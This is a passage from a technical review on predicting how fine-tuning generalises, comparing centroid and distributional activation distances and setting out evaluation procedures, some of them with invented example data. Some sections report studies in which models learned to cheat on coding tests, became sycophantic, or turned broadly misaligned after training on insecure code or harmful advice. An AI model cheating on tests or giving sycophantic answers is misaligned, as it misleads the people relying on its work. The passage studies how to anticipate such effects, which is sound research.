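Effective task complexity describes the evaluation set alone. Gao divides its activations into as many clusters as the task has labels and computes the entropy of the cluster sizes, $\sum_k \pi_k \log (1/\pi_k)$, where $\pi_k$ is the share of activations in cluster $k$. Two equal clusters have an entropy of 1 bit, and a 90–10 split has 0.47 bits.

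For six pairs of language tasks, Gao fine-tuned BERT on one task and tested it on the other without further training. The paper reports how much of the variance in error each quantity explains, but fitting straight lines to the values it lists for each pair gives very different results. The table includes KL divergence, an asymmetric measure related to JS divergence.

| Predictor | R² in the paper | R² from the listed values |
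|---|---|---|
| Feature overlap rate | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Task complexity | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Wasserstein-2 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| MMD | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| KL divergence | 0.11 | 0.14 |

The paper gives an R² of 0.83 for overlap and complexity together, which cannot be right for the listed values if complexity alone explains 96% of the variance. On those values, Wasserstein distance predicts transfer almost as well as the two new quantities, and six pairs are far too few to show which predicts better.

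The paper also lists complexities of 1.04 and 1.18 bits for a task with two labels, but two labels give two clusters, so the complexity cannot exceed 1 bit. The proof of its error bound replaces $\sqrt{1 - \text{overlap}}$ with $1 - \text{overlap}$ as if the second were larger, but at an overlap of 0.75 the first is 0.5 and the second is 0.25. The study is therefore weak evidence against distributional distances. Gao also computed both quantities after fine-tuning, so neither could be used to predict transfer before training.

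### Distances between spans of reasoning

Chen and colleagues compared correct and incorrect solutions to math problems and found an advantage for distributional measures in a different task, assigning credit to tokens during reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives every token in a solution the same credit or blame for the result. Their method gives more weight to tokens in spans whose activations lie far from those of every span in solutions with the opposite outcome. With Wasserstein distance, it raised the average score of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on five math tests from 49.6% to 51.2%.

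They then replaced Wasserstein distance with MMD, Chamfer distance, or the cosine distance between the average activations of two spans. Chamfer distance averages the distance from each activation to its nearest neighbor in the other set. At their best, Wasserstein, MMD and Chamfer all beat standard training and differed only slightly from each other. Cosine leveled off at 48.4%, compared with 48.8% for standard training.

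Chen and colleagues conclude that weighting tokens by the cosine between averages harms learning, but the gap is about half a point, smaller than the 0.8-point standard deviation across repeated runs of standard training. The comparison also changes two things at once, because cosine ignores the length of the averages as well as the shape of the distributions. A test with Euclidean distance between the averages would show whether the problem is averaging or the loss of length. Even a clear advantage for distributions would show only that they help locate errors in a model's reasoning, not that they predict which prompts training will affect.

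### Comparing movement between layers

The RADAR method from Cadet and colleagues compares how activations move from one layer to the next instead of where they lie at a single layer. Suppose a text's activation moves from (0, 0) at one layer to (3, 4) at the next, a distance of 5. If another text's activation at the first layer is (3, 0), a detour through that point is 3 + 4 = 7 long, 40% longer than the direct path, and includes a 90-degree turn. A detour through a third text's activation at (9, 12) is 15 + 10 = 25 long, 400% longer than the direct path, and reverses direction.

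RADAR records the extra length and the angle over 12 successive steps between layers, for pairs of texts from the same domain and for pairs from different domains. It then fits a mixture of Gaussians to each set of pairs' measurements and computes the KL divergence between the two mixtures in both directions.

Cadet and colleagues tested whether this predicts the benefit of adding another domain's labeled data to a training set. The domains were languages for text and styles, such as photographs and sketches, for images. They measured the benefit as the change in accuracy of a small classifier trained on a frozen model's activations. The baseline was Euclidean distance between centroids. The table gives rank correlations with the benefit, with signs arranged so that higher is better. The sliced OTDD is the fast version of the optimal transport dataset distance.

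| Data and model | Centroid distance | Sliced OTDD | RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroEval text, Qwen3-Embedding | 0.01 | −0.05 | 0.08 |
| EuroEval text, EmbeddingGemma | 0.06 | −0.13 | 0.36 |
| Amazon reviews, Qwen3-Embedding | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Amazon reviews, EmbeddingGemma | 0.13 | −0.07 | 0.12 |
| DomainNet images, CLIP | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet images, DINOv3 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
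| OfficeHome images, CLIP | −0.05 | −0.16 | 0.12 |
| OfficeHome images, DINOv3 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| PACS images, CLIP | −0.11 | 0.13 | −0.10 |
| PACS images, DINOv3 | −0.46 | −0.08 | −0.15 |

RADAR predicted transfer better than centroid distance in seven of the ten settings, while the sliced OTDD predicted it worse in seven. Both are distributional measures, so using more of the distribution is not enough to improve a forecast. Most of the correlations are also weak, especially for text.

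RADAR's seven wins in ten settings probably overstate how well it performs. It won all four settings that used EuroEval or DomainNet, the datasets on which Cadet and colleagues compared design choices. It won three of the other six, but two of those wins were on PACS, where its correlations had the wrong sign. PACS and OfficeHome have only four domains each, which leaves three candidate sources for each target.

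The correlation depended heavily on the choice of divergence, even with the same measurements of movement. Replacing the KL divergence with MMD changed the correlation from 0.53 to about −0.19 for DomainNet with CLIP, and from 0.08 to about 0.25 for EuroEval with Qwen3-Embedding. The Sinkhorn divergence, the corrected form of entropic transport, gave about 0.40 for DomainNet and 0.15 for EuroEval. A forecaster who tries several divergences and reports the best one could therefore find an apparent advantage over centroids by chance.

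### The missing comparison

None of these studies tests whether centroids or whole distributions better predict how fine-tuning changes a language model's open-ended answers. The closest are those by Gao and by Kashyap and colleagues, who fine-tuned a language model on one dataset and tested it on others, but scored it on labels and similarity ratings. The studies of emergent misalignment described earlier do measure changes in open-ended answers, but they use centroids, directions or subspaces, not whole distributions.

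The grid of training and evaluation values from Liu, Bhatia and colleagues could fill the gap without new training, because it compares whole sets and already includes the measured changes in behavior.

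## Running the prediction and checking it

To find out whether whole distributions predict transfer better than centroids for a particular model, a forecaster can train a copy of the model on each of several prompt sets, test each copy on the other sets, and compare the results with forecasts made beforehand. The forecasts take little compute because they only require running the model on the prompts before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the copies and judging their answers take most of the compute.

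### The procedure

1. Choose the behavior, the judge, the wording of the judge's question and any threshold. Score the untrained model on every prompt set.
2. Draw each prompt set at random from its source, with the same number of prompts in every set.
3. Put all the prompts in the same chat template, and record the format and length of each one.
4. Choose a token position and layers without looking at any results from the training runs to be forecast. The last prompt token and a band of middle layers are reasonable defaults.
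5. Run the untrained model and record the activations. Scale each one to length 1 if lengths vary widely, since length can otherwise dominate the distances.
6. Compute the squared distance between the centroids of each pair of sets. This is the mean part.
7. Compute the squared Wasserstein-2 distance for each pair and subtract the mean part, which leaves the shape part.
8. Compute both parts for random halves of the same set, and subtract these noise floors.
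9. Write down the forecast.
10. Fine-tune a copy of the model on each set, using the same settings.
11. Score every copy on every other set, subtract the untrained model's scores, and compare the changes with the forecast.

An evaluation set needs hundreds of prompts. Zhang and colleagues trained one Qwen model on the same financial advice under several learning-rate schedules. Runs with a lower training loss usually gave more harmful answers, so they looked for the largest exception, where the run with the lower loss was less harmful. On 24 ordinary user questions, the largest such gap was 19 points on the 100-point scale. On 200 questions it was only 4 points, so most of the larger gap was probably noise. The usual pattern also means a training set can cause more harm simply because the model fits it more closely, so recording each run's final training loss is useful.

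Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe one way to choose layers in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They took a Qwen model that had learned to cheat on coding tests, replaced its activations with those of the original model one layer at a time, and checked whether it cheated less. Only layers 11 to 19 of the 36 made much difference, so the team averaged its distances over those layers. The method needs a fine-tuned model, but a forecaster could use one from an earlier project.

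The noise floor matters most for the shape part. In this invented example, every sample contains 200 prompts:

| | A and B | Halves of one set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean part | 0.040 | 0.004 | 0.036 |
| Shape part | 0.260 | 0.240 | 0.020 |

The shape part is more than six times as large as the mean part before the subtraction and about half as large afterward. The samples have to be the same size in both columns because smaller samples have a higher floor.

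Distances by themselves only rank the evaluation sets. Forecasting how much the score on each set will change also requires results from earlier training runs that show how many points of harm correspond to a given distance. Zhao and colleagues warn that their distance predicts relative differences between training contexts and is not a calibrated estimate of how far a behavior will spread.

### Eight prompt sets and 56 pairs

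The numbers in this example are invented. A forecaster has eight prompt sets, trains a copy of the model on each, and tests every copy on the other seven sets. This gives 8 × 7 = 56 ordered pairs of sets, each with a distance and a measured transfer.

These pairs are not independent, because each set appears in 14 of them, seven times as the training set and seven as the evaluation set. If one set's prompts easily draw harmful answers, all seven transfers to that set will be high. If the correlation between distance and transfer were −0.5, its 95% confidence interval would run from −0.67 to −0.27 with 56 independent pairs, but from −0.89 to 0.32 with only eight independent cases. The real uncertainty is probably in between.

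A permutation test can account for this by shuffling the sets instead of the pairs:

1. Arrange the distances in one 8 × 8 grid and the transfers in another, with the sets in the same order.
2. Compute the correlation over the 56 cells off the diagonal.
3. Shuffle the names of the sets in the distance grid, so that each set's row and column move together.
4. Recompute the correlation, and repeat for all 40,320 possible orders or a large random sample of them.
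5. Find the share of orders with a correlation at least as strong as the original. This is the p-value.

As an extreme example, suppose four of the sets ask for advice and four ask for code. The distance is 1 within each group and 3 between groups, and the transfer is 30 points within each group and 10 between groups, so the correlation is exactly −1. Rearranging the sets within the groups, or swapping the two groups, doesn't change the correlation. This gives 4! × 4! × 2 = 1,152 of the 40,320 possible orders the same correlation, so the p-value is 0.029. Shuffling the 56 transfers individually would give a p-value of about one in four quadrillion, because it would treat a single difference, between advice and code, as 56 separate observations.

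To find out whether the shape part is useful, the forecaster fits

$$\text{predicted transfer} = a - b \times \text{mean part} - c \times \text{shape part}$$

and compares its errors with those of the same formula without the last term. For each set in turn, the forecaster leaves out all 14 pairs that involve it, fits both formulas to the other 42, and predicts the 14. Leaving out one pair at a time would be too easy a test, because both of its sets would still appear in other pairs. The table shows invented root-mean-square errors in percentage points.

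| Set left out | Mean part only | Mean and shape parts |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| Financial advice | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Sports advice | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| Legal advice | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| Recipes | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| Python code | 9.2 | 7.4 |
| Math problems | 8.3 | 8.8 |
| Translation | 7.6 | 7.2 |
| Average | 7.0 | 6.5 |

The shape part lowers the average error by half a point and helps for six of the eight sets, but that isn't convincing. If it were equally likely to help or hurt each set, it would help at least six of them 14% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement is −0.1 to 1.1 points if the eight differences are treated as independent, which makes it too narrow because each pair appears in two rounds. Refitting with the set names shuffled only in the shape grid would show how often an irrelevant measure does as well.

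Both formulas also have to beat a forecast that ignores distance and predicts the average transfer of the 42 remaining pairs. If that forecast had an error of 6.4 points, neither formula would be worth using.

### How a forecast can look better than it is

Choosing the layer after seeing the results inflates the correlation, as it probably did somewhat in Li and colleagues' study. In the eight-set design, the forecaster can avoid this by choosing the layer separately in each round, using only the 42 pairs in the fit.

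In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained many small image classifiers and looked for properties of the activations that predicted how well each would handle new classes of image. They then tested the two best predictors on a separate set of models, 20 public architectures that each came with older and newer weights trained by other people. The newer weights were always more accurate on the original task, but where the older weights scored higher on both predictors, they also did better on the new classes.

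**Prompt format can affect both distance and behavior.** If four of the sets are advice and four are code, the distance may reflect only that difference in format. One check is to compute the correlation within each format. Another is to rewrite some sets in the other format and see whether transfer follows the topic or the format.

Li and colleagues found that format can matter more than topic. In Qwen, the misalignment directions from medical advice and from odd aesthetic preferences had a cosine similarity of 0.80. When the same medical advice was rewritten as code, its direction had a similarity of only 0.46 with the original direction.

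To check for other common causes, a forecaster can also change the distance and see whether transfer changes with it. Zhao and colleagues did this after finding a correlation across 120 fine-tuned models, each of which learned one of four behaviors under one of 15 system prompts. They measured the distance between the model's average activations on 10,000 web texts under the training prompt and under its default prompt. They measured how narrow a behavior stayed as its rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. Behaviors learned farther from the default stayed narrower, with an average correlation of 0.72 for one starting model and 0.59 for the other.

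They then trained a model to respond under a system prompt describing a playful mentor as it would under the default prompt. This brought the average activations under the two prompts closer. Next, they taught the model each behavior under the mentor prompt. As a control, they trained another copy to respond under one unrelated persona as it would under another. The last three columns show how narrow each behavior was, in percentage points.

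| Earlier training | Distance from default | Mentioning goblins | Sycophancy | Cheating on tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Mentor toward default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Unrelated personas | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Moving the mentor prompt toward the default made all three behaviors spread more widely. The control hardly changed the distance, but sycophancy still spread more than it did without any earlier training, so extra training alone may explain part of the increase in sycophancy's spread.

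When a behavior is already common before training, its rate has little room to rise. Distance may therefore seem to predict transfer only because the distant sets started with high rates. The forecaster can check whether distance correlates with the starting rates, and whether distance still improves the forecast once the formula includes those rates.

Mehri and Schütze (2026) tested for rival explanations in this way in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*. They trained models to replace answers they already knew with arbitrary labels, such as a different animal for each continent. They trained on only some of the subjects (cities, in this example) and tested whether the model gave the right labels for the rest. It did so more often when a linear probe could easily read the original answers from its activations before this training. Across 70 relations, the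 correlation was 0.87 to 0.92 within each of 11 models. It held up after they controlled for the number of training subjects and answers, how accurately the model knew the original facts, and how often the subjects appeared in its pretraining text. Changing the random seed, the assignment of labels or the type of label made little difference.

**Transfer that depends on direction.** This limits how well a symmetric distance can predict. If $V$ is the variance of the 56 transfers and $D$ is the root-mean-square difference between the two directions, the highest correlation any symmetric measure can reach is

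$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{D^2}{4V}}$$

With a variance of 100 and a typical difference of 12 points, the ceiling is 0.80. A low ceiling is a reason to try a measure that depends on direction, such as the average distance from each evaluation prompt to its nearest training prompt.

If two training sets have the same prompts but different responses, their prompt activations are identical and can't be used to predict different outcomes. Including such a pair in the design exposes this limitation. Zhang and colleagues built a pair from chemistry questions on a public forum, using the most upvoted answers in one set and the most downvoted in the other. Both sets caused broad misalignment, but the downvoted answers caused more.

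### Baselines to beat

The simplest baselines use only the text. A forecaster can compare the prompt sets with a separate text-embedding model, or compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their word frequencies. The divergence did well in Kashyap and colleagues' tests. Li and colleagues did not test a text-based measure, so comparing the prompts' wording alone might have produced some of the correlation they found between distance and harm.

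Another baseline is the model's score before training, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiments this was only weakly related to its score afterward. They point out that if the model's prior tendencies fully explained its later scores, training on different narrow datasets would produce nearly the same score on each question, but it did not.

### Gradient similarity

Gradients include information about the responses, which prompt activations leave out. Let $\nabla \ell(z)$ be the gradient of the loss on a training example $z$, which shows how the loss changes with each weight. After one step of training on $z$ with learning rate $\eta$, the loss on another example $z'$ changes by approximately

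$$-\eta\, \nabla \ell(z) \cdot \nabla \ell(z')$$

For the linear output described earlier, each gradient is the prompt's error times its activation. The dot product of two gradients is therefore the dot product of their activations, multiplied by both errors. Two examples with the same prompt and opposite errors have opposite gradients.

In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used this to choose training data for a particular skill. They first trained a model briefly on a random 5% of 270,000 examples. They then ranked all the examples by how similar their gradients were to those of a few examples of the skill, and trained on the top 5%. They used cosine similarity because the dot product favored short responses, whose average gradients are larger. The table shows average scores for Llama 2 7B on three benchmarks of knowledge, multilingual question answering and reasoning.

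| How they chose the training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 46.0 |
| Word frequencies | 46.7 |
| Last-token activations | 42.8 |
| Gradients of the pretrained model | 46.2 |
| Gradients after brief training | 49.3 |

Gradients predicted transfer best, but only when computed after the brief training run. Gradients from the pretrained model did hardly better than chance, so they are little use for forecasting before any training. Gradients also take a lot of compute. Computing them for the 270,000 examples took 48 hours on one A100 graphics processor.

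Later work reversed the ranking of activations and gradients. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) averaged the last layer's activations over all tokens, weighted by position, instead of using only the last token. They chose 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000 for each of seven benchmarks. The average score was 46.4 with activations, 44.2 with LESS, and 42.7 and 42.1 with two text-embedding models. These scores come from single training runs, but the activation method also had the best average, 50.5, with a pool of 5.8 million examples, where LESS needed too much compute to run. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) improved on the activation method by 0.7 to 1.5 points by compressing the activations.

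The two studies probably disagree about activations because they summarized them differently. Both included responses as well as prompts when computing activations, so neither shows that activations from prompts alone would work as well. Both also measured how much the chosen data improved a skill, whereas a forecaster usually wants to know which prompts a given training set will affect.

*Follow the Gradient* includes a small test of that question. For each item in a math benchmark, the researchers found the training example with the most similar gradient and used this similarity to predict whether the model would newly answer the item correctly after training. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.684, where 0.5 is chance. To save time, the researchers computed gradients only for the last four blocks of the network. With a small model, this let them process 939,343 training examples in about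 an hour on eight H100 processors.

They also tested whether gradients can distinguish insecure code from closely matched secure code, the kind of distinction that prompt activations can miss. They collected misaligned answers from two models that other researchers had trained on insecure code, and compared the gradients of those answers with the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure examples. The gradients of insecure examples tended to be more similar to those of the misaligned answers, with an AUROC of 0.604 for Qwen and 0.865 for Mistral. But both the gradients and the misaligned answers came from models already fine-tuned, so this was not a forecast.

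### Examples in the prompt

A forecaster can also put training examples in the untrained model's prompt and see how it answers the evaluation questions. This takes little compute and takes the responses into account, but it may imitate fine-tuning poorly. The eight evil examples that Li and colleagues used did not produce the same pattern of harm as training on insecure code. However, this was not a direct test of the baseline, because the examples were answers to the standard questions about emergent misalignment and did not come from the insecure code dataset. Li and colleagues also cite work by Afonin and colleagues in which narrow examples in the prompt did cause broad misalignment.

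Researchers have tried to close the gap by training models to predict how they would answer questions after fine-tuning. They used 100 sets of questions with slightly harmful advice, each on a different subject, such as careers or finance. For each pair of sets, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on the first and recorded its answers to questions from the second. They then showed the original model a few examples from the first set, followed by a question from the second, and trained it to give the fine-tuned copy's answer. They trained it on the 2,500 pairs formed from 50 of the sets and tested it on pairs that involved the other 50.

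A judge scored the predicted and actual answers for evilness, and the researchers measured how far apart the scores were. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted its own scores better than it did with only the examples in its prompt. It also beat baselines built from shuffled results, including one that used the correct evaluation set but a random training set.

For a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the predictions did worse than the shuffled results, and almost all the variation came from the evaluation set rather than the training set. The method also worked fairly well for a 14-billion-parameter model trained on unrelated trivia and preferences, but a person could have guessed many of those effects, such as a link between wanting to be an artist and handling stress with creative activities. The researchers could not reproduce more surprising kinds of generalization in models of up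 to 14 billion parameters, so they could not test whether the method predicts them.

The shuffled results are a useful baseline for distances too. In the eight-set design, the forecaster can predict the transfer from A to B by averaging the transfers to B from the other six training sets. A distance that predicts no better than this average may still identify evaluation sets that are easy to change, but it doesn't help predict which training set will change them.

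### Whether the best measure stays the best

The measure that predicts best in one comparison may not do so in another. In computer vision, researchers use transferability metrics to estimate how well a pretrained model will perform after fine-tuning on a labeled dataset, and published comparisons of these metrics often contradict each other. To find out why, Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues ran 715,000 comparisons of five metrics in *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?* (2022).

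They needed relatively little training to do this. For segmentation (labeling every pixel of an image), they trained one network on each of 17 datasets and fine-tuned each version on the other 16. They reused the results with many combinations of target dataset, pool of pretrained models and statistic used to score the metrics. They did the same for image classification with 19 architectures. The table shows how well the rankings of the metrics agreed when only one of these choices changed. A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no agreement.

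| What changed | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Target dataset | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Scoring statistic | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Pool of pretrained models | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The metric LogME was the best in 56% of the segmentation comparisons but only 17% of the classification ones. Another metric, NLEEP, was the best in 4% of the segmentation comparisons and 73% of the classification ones.

A trivial baseline, counting the classes in each task, also did surprisingly well. Agostinelli and colleagues made 100 smaller tasks from each of four datasets by keeping between 2% and 100% of the classes, a common way to test these metrics. The number of classes predicted accuracy with an average rank correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the best metric and −0.78 for LogME. When every task had the same number of classes, the best metric's correlation fell to 0.54 and LogME's rose to 0.46.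 Prompt length or the starting rate of harm could play the same role as the number of classes in a forecast of training transfer.

The results can also depend on which sample is drawn. *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (2026) criticizes earlier studies for often drawing each small dataset from a larger one only once. A comparison of centroids and whole distributions should therefore repeat the draw of prompts and cover several models and behaviors. The most useful result would be how often each measure predicts transfer better, and by how much.

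| Question | Measure to start with | Most important check |
|---|---|---|
| Which single prompts will change? | Cosine distance from the training centroid | Does it predict better than the untrained model's scores? |
| Which evaluation sets will change? | Squared distance between centroids | Does it lower the error on sets left out of the fit? |
| Which training set will cause most change? | Difference between the training responses and the model's own | Can it separate good and bad answers to the same prompts? |
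| Does the whole distribution help? | Shape part of the squared Wasserstein-2 distance | Does adding it lower the error on sets left out of the fit? |
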